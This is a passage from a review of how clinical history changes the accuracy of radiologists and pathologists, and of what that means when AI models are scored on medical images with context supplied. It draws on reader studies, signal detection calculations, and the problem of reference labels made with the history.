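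The same rise in accuracy can come from different processes. One reader may combine the history with a visual finding, while another guesses from the text alone once there is enough of it. Buckley and colleagues found that models did better on quiz questions with longer text, while the journal's human respondents did not. This might indicate such a difference in process, but it compares different questions, not the same questions with and without text. Questions with longer text may have been harder for people in other ways, so the result doesn't show that the respondents made no use of the text.

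The word "legitimate" is also ambiguous. A doctor's use of the history is legitimate because it helps the patient, but the doctor's score with the history still doesn't measure image reading alone. The same would be true of models even if the analogy between doctors and models held perfectly.

The case for including context can also be made without the analogy, because a model might use the history quite differently from a doctor and still give patients more accurate diagnoses. The analogy matters most when someone infers from a model's improvement with context that it must be reasoning as an expert would.

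### The case for measuring what the image adds

The last view comes from research on medical tests in general. Moons and Grobbee argue in *Diagnostic studies as multivariable, prediction research* that doctors never interpret a test in isolation, because they have already taken a history and examined the patient. A test is worth doing if it changes the probability of disease beyond what those steps established, which sensitivity and specificity don't measure. An exercise test for heart disease, for example, could be accurate by itself and still add little to what the doctor already knew.

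Weisenthal and Chowdhry describe how to measure directly what a test result adds to the patient's information. Researchers estimate the probability of disease from that information alone, then again with the test result included, and compare the two estimates. This avoids multiplying ratios that may not be independent. The image gain applies the same idea to AI testing, and Asadi and colleagues recommend reporting it. They therefore support both this view and the claim that context inflates scores.

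Miettinen, Henschke and Yankelevitz (1998), in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, separate reading an image from interpreting it. On their account, the test should end with descriptive findings, such as the number of areas of lung without blood flow. A statistical model fitted to patient data then turns the findings into a probability, and can include the history in the same calculation. The fitted weights account for any overlap between the information in the history and the image.

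They reanalysed 731 lung scans from a study of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The original study had sorted findings into fixed categories, so a scan with two large defects and one with ten could both count as "high probability". That scheme put 62% of patients in the intermediate category, whereas the fitted model gave only 11% a probability between 20% and 60%. They fitted and assessed the model on the same patients, which overstates its performance, but the result suggests that the original categories discarded useful information.

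This separation would solve much of the double-counting problem if findings were independent of the history, but they may not be. If Chilcote is right that the history changes what a radiologist sees, the history will already have influenced the list of findings. Willis (2012) also found evidence that the likelihood ratios of X-rays read by junior doctors may change with how common the disease is. If so, the ratio of 6 in the earlier example might not be a fixed property of the image.

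Measuring what the image adds by the change in accuracy misses any effect that doesn't change the model's answer. If an image raises a model's confidence in the right diagnosis from 60% to 95%, it has added a lot, but accuracy stays the same. Comparing the model's stated probabilities would detect this, provided they are reliable.

The gain from adding the image also depends on the context supplied. It may be small even for a model that reads images well, because the text may already have given the answer. A large gain shows that the image mattered, but not whether the context helped the model read it. This view leads to the most informative test of the three, but a single number isn't enough to settle every question that arises under the other two.

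### The facts that divide the views

Part of the disagreement is about which claim matters, and no experiment can settle that. The rest depends on three matters of fact.

Clinical context can raise a score in at least three ways. It can help a model detect a fracture it would otherwise have missed, in which case the higher score partly reflects better image reading and it would be a mistake to call it inflated. The model may instead detect nothing new but weigh the same finding properly against the history, which is good diagnosis but not better vision. Or it may merely name the disease that best fits the text, in which case the worry about inflation is justified.

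It also matters how much of the answer the text contains. If the prompt gives only the patient's age, most of the answer must still come from the image, whereas "post-transplant patient" may leave very little to find there. Someone could reasonably accept a score obtained with the age and distrust one obtained with the transplant history, so a general verdict on context is unlikely to be right for every test.

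The third view is that a score obtained with context measures whether a reader resists wrong text. Buckley and colleagues found that GPT-4V usually abandoned answers it had got right from the image alone when a fictional colleague suggested a wrong one. But even a perfect reasoner should sometimes give way to misleading text. For example, a patient who has the disease might have the same starting odds of 1 to 4. An image with a likelihood ratio of 6 raises the probability of disease to 60%. If a misleading history has a likelihood ratio of one third, correctly combining the two gives only 33%, and the reasoner will wrongly judge disease unlikely.

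If the image is much clearer, with a ratio of 60, the probability is 83% despite the misleading history. A reader who weighs evidence well should therefore follow wrong text more often when the image is ambiguous than when it is clear. A reader who follows it equally often in both cases isn't giving the image its proper weight, even if the score with correct text is high.

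## How clinical history changes radiologists' accuracy

The comparison between experts and models starts from the claim that radiologists diagnose more accurately when they know the patient's history. Researchers have tested this since at least 1963, usually by showing the same radiologists the same images twice, with more information one of the times. Most studies found that history helps, though the size of the benefit varies widely. The reason for the benefit matters as much as its size. A radiologist who knows the history may notice more in the image, interpret the same findings better, or simply become more willing to diagnose disease.

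### What the reviews found

Loy and Irwig's 2004 review included 16 articles. Eleven compared areas under the ROC curve, and the other five reported only sensitivity and specificity. Ten used patients' real clinical information, and six used plausible information written for the study. In some studies, clinical history raised sensitivity without lowering specificity, a pattern Chilcote had described in 1990.

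Castillo and colleagues found 16 studies that measured accuracy, two of which showed no change. They judged the designs too different to combine statistically, so their review doesn't estimate an average gain. They rated the quality of the studies at a median of 4 out of 9. Health Imaging reports on a later review by Yapp and colleagues, which covered 22 studies. Radiologists did better with history in 15 studies and worse in one, with no significant change in the other six.

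The individual experiments are more informative than these three reviews. The reviews cover many of the same decades and probably many of the same studies, so they aren't independent confirmations. Counting significant results also doesn't show how large the benefit is. A study with few readers can miss a real gain, and one with carefully chosen cases can find a much larger gain than radiologists would get in practice.

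### Where history helped and where it did not

A 1981 experiment by Doubilet and Herman found one of the largest effects. Readers interpreted seven chest X-rays that contained eight subtle abnormalities. They found 38% of the abnormalities when the clinical history was unrelated and 84% when it suggested the abnormality. They also made nine false-positive calls, all for abnormalities that the history suggested. Castillo and colleagues summarise this experiment and most of the older studies below.

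The 46-point difference was measured against an unrelated history rather than no history, so it is not a context gain as defined earlier. The unrelated history may have drawn attention to the wrong part of the X-ray. The difference also comes from only seven X-rays, and real request forms often don't point to the abnormality as clearly.

*Impact of clinical history on film interpretation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 1992) used a more ordinary mix of 55 normal and 54 abnormal cases. Three pairs of trainee radiologists and one pair of qualified radiologists read the X-rays without the history, then read them again a month later with the request and the patient's chart. They rated their confidence on a six-point scale, and the mean area under the ROC curve rose from 0.75 to 0.84.

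A few experiments changed only what radiologists knew about the location of the problem. In 1992 Rickett and colleagues gave seven readers 50 X-rays of injured limbs, first with a description such as "injured hand" and then with the exact site of the symptoms. The share of correct answers rose from 72.3% to 80.3%. All seven missed fewer injuries, but one did not become more accurate overall, so that reader must have made more false-positive calls.

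Sarwar and colleagues (2014) gave seven readers of 226 foot X-rays a drawing that marked where each patient's foot hurt most. The drawing raised their detection of subtle fractures from 67% to 73%. Specificity hardly changed, rising from 93% to 94%, and average reading time fell from 53 to 50 seconds. Doshi and colleagues (2017) gave patients with abdominal pain a questionnaire about their symptoms, earlier operations and the site of the pain. When two readers of 100 CT scans had the answers, one found the cause of the pain in seven more cases and the other in four more.

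An injured foot normally hurts whether or not a bone is broken, so the site of the pain is weak evidence that there is a fracture but good evidence of where it would be. If radiologists are more accurate when they know the site, it is probably mostly because they look in the right place. Some of the gain may also come from giving more weight to what they see there, since a faint line at the painful spot deserves more suspicion than the same line elsewhere.

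Two studies from 1990 found no benefit. Cooperstein and colleagues had five radiologists read 247 chest X-rays with and without clinical history. History made no significant difference for any of the abnormalities, which included lung nodules and pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). Good and colleagues ran a comparable study, and *Association between clinical history in the radiographic request and diagnostic accuracy* (Bergamaschi, Huber and colleagues, 2023) describes its result as a decrease in accuracy. Chance may explain the decrease, since Loy and Irwig found no significant loss of accuracy in any study they reviewed.

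Berbaum and Franken criticised both studies because the readers had to look for particular diseases. They argued that in practice, history guides a search through a much wider range of possible diagnoses. A radiologist asked to look for a nodule already has much of that guidance. Bergamaschi and colleagues add that the researchers deliberately left out any clinical information that pointed to the disease, which removed the most useful part of the history.

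This criticism is persuasive. If it is right, history should help least when the question already names the disease. A study of head CT scans by von Kummer and colleagues (1996) is consistent with this. The six readers knew that all 45 patients came from a group with stroke, and also learning which side of the body was weak made no significant difference. In a 1988 experiment by Berbaum and colleagues, a tentative diagnosis helped six readers find complex chest lesions but not simple nodules. Still, nobody gave the X-rays from the 1990 studies to radiologists with a more open-ended task, so we don't know whether history would have helped them.

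The prediction also affects comparisons between radiologists and AI. Many models are tested on whether one named finding is present, as in Lotfinia and colleagues' yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Radiologists might gain little from history on such a test, even if it helps them a lot in their usual work. A model that gained more than they did on the test would not necessarily rely on history more than radiologists do in practice.

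The effect of clinical history also seems to depend on how clearly the image shows the disease. Mullins and colleagues (2002) compared routine reports on 561 head CT scans and 409 MRI scans with the patients' final diagnoses. On CT, where early strokes are often faint, radiologists detected 52% of strokes when the request mentioned a possible stroke and 38% when it did not. On MRI, they detected about 95% either way. The requests that mentioned stroke were for different patients from those that did not, so part of the CT difference may be due to more obvious strokes among patients whose doctors already suspected one. Still, the earlier likelihood-ratio calculations would predict this pattern, since history can change little when the image is very clear.

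*Impact of clinical history on chest radiograph interpretation* (2012) measured how well six readers agreed on signs of pneumonia, using kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. History had little effect on agreement about the two most reliable signs, which are fluid around the lungs and shadows from filled air sacs. For air bronchograms, which are airways that stand out as dark branches against filled lung, kappa rose from 0.32 to 0.53 with the history. This suggests that history matters more for signs that are hard to judge, though readers who share a history can also agree on the same mistake.

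### When a threshold shift looks like better diagnosis

The false positives in Doubilet and Herman's experiment raise the possibility that history mainly makes radiologists more suspicious. Castillo and colleagues also mention work by Littlefair and colleagues in which radiologists who expected more disease called normal images abnormal more often. Depending on the mix of cases, a lower threshold for calling an image abnormal can raise accuracy without making radiologists better at telling normal images from abnormal ones.

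Signal detection theory gives a simple way to calculate the effect. It assumes every image produces some level of suspicion in the reader. These levels follow a bell curve among healthy patients and an identical curve, shifted upwards, among diseased patients. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is called d′ and measures discrimination. The reader calls a case diseased if the suspicion exceeds a threshold.

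Suppose d′ is 1.5 and the reader sets the threshold 0.761 standard deviations above the average for healthy patients. Then 77% of diseased patients score above it and 78% of healthy patients score below it. If the clinical history then makes the reader more suspicious in every case, the effect is the same as lowering the threshold to 0.374.

| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
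| Sensitivity | 77% | 87% |
| Specificity | 78% | 65% |
| Accuracy if 80% of cases are diseased | 77% | 83% |
| Accuracy if 50% of cases are diseased | 77% | 76% |

Changing the threshold leaves the area under the ROC curve at 0.86, but it raises accuracy by about 5 points in a test where most cases are diseased and lowers it slightly in a balanced test.

This worry clearly applies to *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging* (Schön, Sinzig and colleagues, 2022), because 64 of the 84 patients had tumours. Three radiologists first searched CT scans of the chest and abdomen for a primary tumour, the place where a cancer started, without any clinical information. At least three months later, they read the scans again with the information from the scan request, minus any suspected diagnosis. Accuracy rose from 77% to 87%.

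A threshold shift alone is a poor explanation for this gain. Sensitivity rose from 73% to 83%. If the radiologists had achieved that only by lowering their thresholds, then under the same model their specificity would have fallen from 92% to about 85%, or about 51 correct answers in the 60 readings of tumour-free scans. Instead, they got 59 right, up from 55. The 60 readings come from only 20 patients, so the rise in specificity may be due to chance, but there is no sign of the expected fall.

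Schön and colleagues conclude that clinical information is especially important for residents. With it, the resident's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, while accuracy rose from 77% to 83% for a radiologist with 10 years' experience and from 85% to 92% for one with 15. But the resident and the most experienced radiologist each eliminated about half of their errors, while the radiologist with 10 years' experience eliminated about a quarter. The study had only one reader at each level, so it can't show how experience changes the value of clinical history.

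The gains also varied by type of cancer. Accuracy for lung cancer rose from 63% to 89%, while accuracy for cancer that began in the liver fell from 74% to 70%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy in detecting cancer that had spread rose from 80% to 85% for lymph nodes and from 85% to 86% for spread through the blood, but neither change was statistically significant.

### Seeing more or weighing the evidence better

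Better discrimination doesn't prove that radiologists saw more in the images, because the clinical history is itself evidence about who is ill. A radiologist who adjusts ratings to fit the history may separate patients with and without disease better even if every image looks the same as before.

Signal detection theory can also show how informative the history would have to be to explain a gain in this way. If a reader combines two independent sources of evidence as well as possible, the square of the combined d′ is the sum of the squares of the separate ones. In the study by Song and colleagues, the area of 0.75 without history corresponds to a d′ of 0.954, and the area of 0.84 with history to 1.406. The history would need a d′ of

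√(1.406² − 0.954²) = 1.03

which corresponds to an area of about 0.77.

If the requests and charts alone were enough for someone to separate Song's normal and abnormal cases with an area under the ROC curve of 0.77, the whole gain could have come from weighing the evidence. That level of accuracy is quite plausible with a patient's full chart. The experiment didn't test people on the histories without the X-rays, so it can't show whether the gain arose this way.

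In 1994, Berbaum and colleagues had nine readers interpret 64 chest and abdominal X-rays of children, each under three conditions. In one, the readers knew only the child's age and sex. In another, they received the clinical history before viewing the X-ray, and in the third, they received the same history afterwards.

| Clinical history | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| None | 0.675 |
| After viewing | 0.693 |
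| Before viewing | 0.745 |

History raised the area under the curve by 0.070 when radiologists received it before looking at the images, but by only 0.018 when they received it afterwards, and only the larger gain was statistically significant. About three quarters of the benefit therefore depended on knowing the history before looking. If history only helped radiologists weigh what they had seen, its timing should hardly matter, because they have the same evidence in both cases by the time they decide. The natural explanation is that the history guided the search or made a faint abnormality noticeable. Receiving the history afterwards could not help radiologists reinterpret an abnormality they had never noticed.

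This is the best evidence that history changes how radiologists look at an image, not just what they conclude from it. Castillo and colleagues also interpret it as an effect on perception. The finding fits the gains from knowing the site of pain, which mostly helps a reader look in the right place.

However, the result may reflect readers' reluctance to change an answer more than a difference in what they saw. People often stick to a first impression, so readers may have failed to make proper use of a late history even when they had noticed the relevant shadow. A record of everything each reader noticed before giving a diagnosis would help distinguish these explanations. If history led readers to list abnormalities they otherwise never mentioned, reluctance to revise couldn't fully explain the result.

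The gain of 0.018 could still reflect a real benefit from weighing the evidence, because a benefit of that size could easily go undetected with 64 X-rays. The balance might also be different for other images. When a shadow is obvious but has several possible causes, the radiologist can see it without help, and the history may be useful mainly for choosing between the causes.

History can also raise a score more simply, by prompting radiologists to mention something they would otherwise have left out. In Cohen and Ellett's (2012) study of reports on children's abdominal X-rays, 95% of reports gave the position of a feeding tube when the referring clinician had asked about it, compared with 4 of 13 when the clinician had not. In a study of 79 neck MRI scans by Aubin and colleagues (2010), six radiologists never described abnormalities of the vertebral arteries when they had only the patient's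 symptoms, and always did when the referring clinician asked about those arteries.

When radiologists left out a feeding tube that no one had asked about, they probably saw it but didn't think it worth reporting. A study that scores free-text reports would count this omission as a missed finding, so the clinical question would appear to improve detection. The same could happen when researchers score a model's free-text report.

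### When the history also shapes the reference diagnosis

The study by Bergamaschi and colleagues is a close radiology counterpart to the veterinary pathology study by Aubreville and colleagues. Six veterinary radiologists read chest X-rays of 30 ill and 30 healthy dogs, first with no information about the animal, then again within 12 weeks with the signalment (such as age, breed and sex), the owner's complaint, the examination findings and any test results. Accuracy rose from 64.4% to 75.2%.

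Accuracy rose from 51.1% to 65.4% among the ill dogs and from 77.5% to 85.0% among the healthy ones, although the increase among healthy dogs could be due to chance. As in the cancer study, a simple shift in the threshold for calling a case abnormal would have raised one figure and lowered the other. The share of diagnoses the radiologists made with high confidence also rose, from 53.8% to 65.9%.

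The design makes this gain hard to interpret for two reasons. The reading with history always came second, so memory or practice may have contributed. The researchers also used the history to help decide which dogs counted as ill. They confirmed heart failure, the most common diagnosis, using an ultrasound scan of the heart together with the dog's clinical presentation. They confirmed one dog's bruised lung partly from a clear history of trauma.

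The choice of healthy dogs may have mattered even more. The researchers excluded any dog with signs of lung or heart disease in its record, such as a cough, laboured breathing or a heart murmur. Someone could therefore have identified many of the healthy dogs from the histories alone. The exclusions are a sensible way to make sure that the controls are healthy, but they make the history look more useful than it would be in a clinic, where dogs with a cough sometimes have normal lungs.

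Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran a much larger experiment that avoided the problem of reading order. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients and randomly varied whether a reading came with the clinical history, which consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Some readings also came with an AI system's predictions, which did not significantly change the effect of the history.

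The radiologists estimated the probability that each of two broad kinds of abnormality was present. The reference was 1 if five chest specialists on average thought the abnormality more likely than not, and 0 otherwise. Without history or AI help, the radiologists' estimates differed from the reference by 0.226 on average. History reduced this difference by 0.009, or 4.0%. The effect was statistically significant but far smaller than in most of the older experiments.

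The five specialists had also seen the history, so part of the improvement might come from giving readers the same information the specialists had. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis with other reference standards, including the average opinion of the other radiologists in the experiment.

| Source of the reference | Change in distance with history | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Five specialists, with history | −0.009 | 0.004 |
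| Other participants, with history | −0.014 | 0.004 |
| Other participants, X-ray only | +0.003 | 0.004 |

Clinical history brought radiologists closer to a reference standard made with that history, but not to one made from the X-ray alone. The paper describes its results as qualitatively robust to different reference standards, but whether clinical history shows a benefit depends on which one is used.

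History may still have been useful, since the panels that had it may have been closer to the truth. The experiment can't show which reference was better, because every reference came from radiologists' opinions rather than an independent test for the disease.

Agarwal and colleagues also adjusted the radiologists' probabilities for general over- or underconfidence by replacing each stated probability with how often the reference was positive at that level. The benefit of history then shrank to 0.002 (standard error 0.003), which is indistinguishable from zero. The radiologists' probabilities had averaged 23%, while the reference counted the abnormalities as present in only about 15% of cases. If history merely led the radiologists to state generally lower probabilities, they would have moved closer to the reference in most cases without separating ill and healthy patients any better. This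 would be the reverse of the threshold shift in the earlier example, with readers becoming less suspicious in a test where most answers are negative.

### Readers who mention the history

*CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) collected spoken reasoning about 50,312 chest X-rays from 501 readers in 71 countries. Only 222 were fully qualified staff radiologists, and the rest were residents or fellows. Readers mentioned the clinical context in 54.9% of the interpretations where it was available. Those interpretations scored 29.4% for agreement with the original radiology report, compared with 24.9% for the ones that didn't mention the context.

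This 4.5-point difference shrank to an average of 1.38 points when the researchers compared readers of the same image. The comparison covered the 25,666 X-rays for which at least one reader had mentioned the context and at least one had not. Readers who mentioned it did better on 29.4% of these images, worse on 26.7% and equally well on the rest.

The 1.38-point difference does not isolate the effect of history itself. It could be too small, because readers can use a history without mentioning it, or too large, because readers who mention it may be more careful in general. The original reports were also usually written with the same context, so measuring agreement with them has the problem that Agarwal and colleagues revealed by using alternative references.

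The results for individual findings are more informative than the average, though they come from the comparison that did not match readers on the same image. When readers mentioned the context, agreement was 16.0 points better for pneumothorax, 5.9 for an enlarged heart and 3.9 for shadows in the lung. It was 0.8 points worse for fluid around the lungs, and the other ten categories showed no significant benefit. Sharma and colleagues point out that the request often names or strongly implies the three findings with the largest gains. For example, breathlessness soon after a chest procedure suggests a pneumothorax before anyone looks at the X-ray. Some of radiologists' largest gains from context may therefore occur where the text already contains much of the answer, and a model could also score well in those cases by guessing.

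## How clinical information changes pathologists' diagnoses

Researchers have run far fewer experiments of this kind on pathologists than on radiologists. *The Influence of Clinical Information in the Histopathologic Diagnosis* (Ferrara, Argenyi and colleagues, 2009) reports one of the most detailed. Ten pathologists judged whether each of 99 growths of pigment cells, removed from the skin because they looked suspicious, was a naevus (a benign mole) or a melanoma.

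The pathologists first diagnosed every growth from the slide alone. They then learned the patient's age and sex and the growth's location on the body. Next they received a clinical diagnosis that two of the researchers had agreed on, followed by a photograph of the skin and finally a dermoscopic image, a magnified view of the growth's surface. After each step they gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

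| Newly revealed | Agreement (kappa) | Answers of "unknown" | Changes of diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (slide alone) | 0.57 | 32 | – |
| Age, sex and body site | 0.64 | 9 | 49 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 0.65 | 7 | 8 |
| Photograph | 0.66 | 3 | 19 |
| Dermoscopic image | 0.67 | 1 | 11 |

All ten pathologists agreed on 36 growths when they saw only the slide and on 51 when they had all the information. Their mean confidence rose from 3.9 to 4.4. But the number of growths on which at least seven agreed rose only from 89 to 91, so the information mostly led a few dissenters to join an existing majority and rarely created a new one.

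Some of the extra agreement came from pathologists giving a diagnosis instead of answering "unknown". Those answers fell from 32 to 1, and a single one is enough to prevent a unanimous diagnosis. Kappa for melanoma alone rose only from 0.63 to 0.67, well within the margin of error.

More than half of the 87 changes of diagnosis came after the pathologists learned the patient's age, sex and body site. These may not be the most informative items, because they came first, when the most answers were still undecided. Among reversals between naevus and melanoma, 23 followed the age, sex and site, 7 the clinical diagnosis, 15 the photograph and 9 the dermoscopic image. The changes after the age, sex and site went almost equally in both directions, 26 to naevus and 22 to melanoma, so these facts did not make the pathologists more suspicious of melanoma in general.

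The design has two weaknesses. No one went through the five steps without new information, so some of the added confidence may have come from thinking about the case again. The pathologists also always saw the slide before they got the information. In Berbaum and colleagues' experiment, radiologists gained much less from a history given after the X-ray than from one given before it. Ferrara's pathologists might likewise have gained more if they had known from the start what to look for.

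### More agreement is not more accuracy

The experiment can't show whether the pathologists became more accurate, because it had no independent reference standard. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge this and offer agreement and confidence as indirect measures. A patient's later health would be a poor standard for this disease, because a melanoma that a surgeon removes early may never return, and the patient then fares just as well as someone who had a naevus.

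One of the 99 growths, from the leg of a 20-year-old woman, shows the problem. From the slide alone, three pathologists diagnosed melanoma and seven diagnosed a naevus. With all the information, all ten diagnosed a naevus. Agreement rose by the same amount whatever the growth was, but the share of correct answers rose from 70% to 100% if it was a naevus and fell from 30% to zero if it was a melanoma.

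Pathologists who receive the same misleading fact can all make the same mistake. In *Are pathologists biased by clinical information?*, Skov, Braendstrup and colleagues (1994) gave three pathologists slides of 41 tumours from the lung or its lining. Each slide came once with a history suggesting lung cancer and once with a history suggesting a tumour of the lining, so at least one history was wrong. The history biased diagnoses made from routinely stained slides. When the pathologists also had special stains that identify cell types, the researchers could not demonstrate any bias, though a study this small could easily miss a modest one. Similarly, when radiologists looked for strokes, the information on the request mattered for faint signs on CT but hardly at all for clear ones on MRI.

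Agreement between the pathologist and the referring doctor is no better as a measure. In *A Retrospective Analysis of Concordance Between Clinical and Histopathologic Diagnoses*, Keshwar, Jain and colleagues (2024) examined 338 request forms for mouth biopsies in Nepal. The doctor's and pathologist's diagnoses agreed fully for 52% of the forms with deficient information, 75% of those with short but sufficient information and 87% of the detailed ones. They concluded that detailed clinical information is essential for an accurate diagnosis.

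That may be true, but these figures aren't good evidence for it. A detailed form included the referring doctor's provisional diagnosis, which the pathologist could have followed. Fourteen of the 103 deficient forms had no clinical diagnosis, so agreement was impossible. Doctors who fill in forms carefully may also be better at diagnosis.

### When age or body site is part of the diagnosis

Spitz naevi illustrate Hart's point that the same tissue pattern can mean different things in different patients. A Spitz naevus is a benign growth of large, unusual-looking cells that can closely resemble a melanoma. Ferrara and colleagues say that pathologists tend to diagnose almost all growths with this appearance as naevi in children, but many as melanomas in adults, particularly those over 30 or 40.

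This reasoning can be correct. Suppose the odds of melanoma before anyone looks at the slide are 1 to 99 for a child and 1 to 1 for an adult, and a certain spitzoid pattern is four times as common in melanomas as in naevi. After the pathologist sees the pattern, the probability of melanoma is 4% for the child and 80% for the adult, so identical slides from the two patients should get different diagnoses.

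The body site can work differently, by changing how strongly a visual feature suggests melanoma. Naevi on the palms, soles, knees, genitals, breasts and a few other "special sites" often have features that would suggest melanoma elsewhere. If a feature is four times as common in melanomas as in naevi on the back, but equally common in both on genital skin, it is good evidence of melanoma on the back and no evidence on genital skin. A pathologist who doesn't know the site therefore can't tell how much weight to give the feature. Moles present from birth pose a similar problem when a doctor biopsies them early in life, because they can contain lumps of dividing cells and cells spreading up through the skin, which would probably lead to a diagnosis of melanoma in another setting.

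*Clinical information*, a guidance note on soft tissue tumours from the International Collaboration on Cancer Reporting (ICCR), makes the pathologist responsible for checking that all the clinical information needed for an accurate diagnosis is available. Its example is a weakened immune system, which matters for Kaposi sarcoma and for certain muscle tumours linked to the Epstein-Barr virus. Pai (2024) writes in *How—and why—to fill up a surgical pathology requisition form* that the clinical diagnosis is often the "starting point" for examining a section.

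Such rules risk becoming self-confirming. If pathologists call a spitzoid growth in a 45-year-old a melanoma partly because of the patient's age, they will record most such growths in middle-aged patients as melanomas, even if many would never have spread. Future pathologists or an AI model could then learn the rule from those records. Only evidence independent of the diagnosis, such as how untreated growths behave, could show how accurate the rule is, but doctors can't ethically leave suspected melanomas in place.

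### Lung and cervical samples with a separate outcome

Cytology, the study of loose cells rather than slices of tissue, offers better evidence because a later biopsy can show whether the diagnosis was right. In *Effect of clinical history on diagnostic accuracy in the cytologic interpretation* (2000), Hughes, D’Antonio and colleagues had five pathologists examine cells brushed from the airways of 97 patients, with and without the clinical history. Biopsies had proved cancer in 49 patients, and the other 48 had benign conditions. Overall accuracy, which the researchers assessed with ROC curves and likelihood ratios, was 0.84 with the history and 0.76 without it.

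Without the history, the pathologists were more reluctant to diagnose cancer and missed more of it. Their benign diagnoses were correct 74.0% of the time, compared with 89.2% when they had the history. Their cancer diagnoses were correct about equally often either way. This is evidence that the history did more than lower their threshold for diagnosing cancer. If that had been its only effect, the extra cancer diagnoses would have been the more doubtful ones, and a larger share of all their cancer diagnoses would have been wrong.

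The history alone could explain the gain, as with Song's chest X-rays, even if the pathologists saw nothing more in the cells. If the two accuracy figures are areas under the ROC curve, a history with an area of about 0.76 on its own would be enough. Facts such as heavy smoking or a mass on a scan could plausibly reach that.

*New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* (2006) proposes a fairer comparison, using the example of breast ultrasound read with or without the patient's mammogram in view. The area under the curve was 4.6% higher with the mammogram. But a doctor who receives a blind ultrasound reading still has the mammogram result and can combine the two. When the researchers compared the combined accuracy of both tests under each way of reading, the difference was much smaller. Most of the apparent gain had come from evidence the doctor already had. Hughes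 and colleagues' gain of 0.08 could shrink in the same way.

Cervical screening gives a more direct test of whether information improves the reading. Nearly all cervical cancer comes from infection with human papillomavirus (HPV), and laboratories increasingly examine cells only from women who test positive for it. In *HPV DNA Testing With Cytology Triage in Cervical Cancer Screening* (Richardson, El-Zein and colleagues, 2015), cytotechnologists, who screen cell samples but aren't pathologists, reread 1,767 smears from three earlier studies. The readers hadn't known the women's HPV status at the first reading but knew it at the second. The table covers the HPV-positive women with a known outcome and counts a smear as positive if it showed at least low-grade changes. Disease means high-grade precancer or cancer.

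| | Women with disease | Sensitivity, status hidden → known | Specificity, status hidden → known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 13 of 242 | 15% → 31% | 93% → 89% |
| DR Congo | 21 of 79 | 62% → 86% | 81% → 66% |
| Brazil | 320 of 501 | 79% → 91% | 62% → 38% |

Every woman in the table was HPV-positive, so knowing this couldn't help a reader tell which of them had disease. It could only make the reader look harder or call smears abnormal more readily. In Brazil, the only group with many cases, d′ (the discrimination measure used earlier) was 1.11 before and 1.04 after, so the change was almost entirely a shift in threshold. Richardson and colleagues had expected more careful reading to improve accuracy and call their result counterintuitive.

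With a lower cut-off that also counted borderline changes as abnormal, the Brazilian readers changed 70 smears from HPV-positive women from normal to abnormal and only 5 from abnormal to normal. For HPV-negative women, they changed 20 from normal to abnormal and 60 from abnormal to normal, so they weren't just growing more suspicious over time. One bias does favour the first reading in Brazil, because its result determined which women had a closer examination of the cervix, and the pathologists who judged the biopsies could know that result.

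*Cytology interpretation after a change to HPV testing in primary cervical screening* (Rebolj, Mathews and colleagues, 2022), a much larger comparison in England, found a better result. It compared 403,269 women whose cells the laboratory examined only if an HPV test was positive with 931,539 whose cells it examined first. The same staff read both kinds of sample. Laboratories referred 4.0% of all screened women directly for further examination when they knew the HPV result, compared with 3.6% when they didn't. For every 1,000 women screened, knowing the result was associated with about four more referrals and two more high-grade lesions detected.

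About half of the additional referrals therefore found serious disease, slightly more than the average for all referrals. A lower threshold alone should have added mostly false alarms. However, the women were not randomly assigned, and the screening rules differed. Testing for HPV first meant that no one examined the cells of HPV-negative women, some of whom would have been false alarms. Rebolj and colleagues credit quality control with preventing overgrading, which may also help explain why their results differ from Richardson's.

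Bergeron, Giorgi-Rossi and colleagues (2015), in *Informed Cytology for Triaging HPV-Positive Women*, estimated that HPV testing followed by informed reading would find 1.58 times as many high-grade lesions as blind reading alone, with about the same number of referrals. The 1.58 includes the benefit of the HPV test itself, because the comparison group had only a smear, so it doesn't measure how much the information improved the reading.

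### How the evidence compares with radiology

The best estimate from pathology is similar to one from radiology. Accuracy rose by 0.08 in the airway study, and the area under the curve rose by 0.09 in the chest X-ray study by Song and colleagues. But the pathology estimate comes from five readers and 97 patients, whereas radiology has more than 20 studies, including the recent experiment with 227 radiologists. The benefit in that experiment was far smaller than in most of the older studies, so a larger study of pathologists might also find a smaller benefit.

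Pathology also has less evidence about how the benefit arises. None of these studies compared showing pathologists the history before the slide with showing it afterwards. In 2004, Loy and Irwig called for studies that covered a wider range of tests and also estimated the accuracy of the clinical information itself. Such an estimate would show how much of a gain could come from the history alone, but neither Ferrara's nor Hughes's study provides one. The veterinary comparison with AI agents adds little, since only one pathologist read its 35 slides. History therefore probably helps pathologists with some diagnoses, but how much it helps in general is much less certain than for radiologists.

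### Scoring AI against pathologists who knew the history

Many tests of AI in pathology take their correct answers from pathologists who had the patient's details. *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies et al., 2025) describes a dataset labelled this way, made from 792 suspected melanomas at eight German hospitals. Eight experts classified each slide as invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma, naevus or something else. They could all see the patient's age, sex, skin type and history of melanoma, and the lesion's location on the body.

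Even with this information, all eight pathologists agreed on only 53.5% of the cases. They all agreed on 10 of the 73 cases finally labelled non-invasive melanoma. When no diagnosis had at least five votes, the most experienced pathologist decided, as happened in 37 of the 199 cases labelled invasive melanoma. That pathologist diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than any other panel member. The panel disagreed with the hospitals' own pathologists in 14.9% of cases, so the same AI model could get noticeably different scores depending on whose diagnoses counted as correct.

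Age alone predicts many of these labels. The panel labelled 89 of the 100 cases in patients under 35 as naevi, so a model that answered "naevus" for all 100 would match the panel's label in 89 of them without using the slides. Much of this pattern is probably biological, because melanoma is rarer in young people. Some may come from experts who knew a patient was young and resolved their doubts in favour of a naevus. The dataset can't separate the two, because no expert read the slides without the patient's details.

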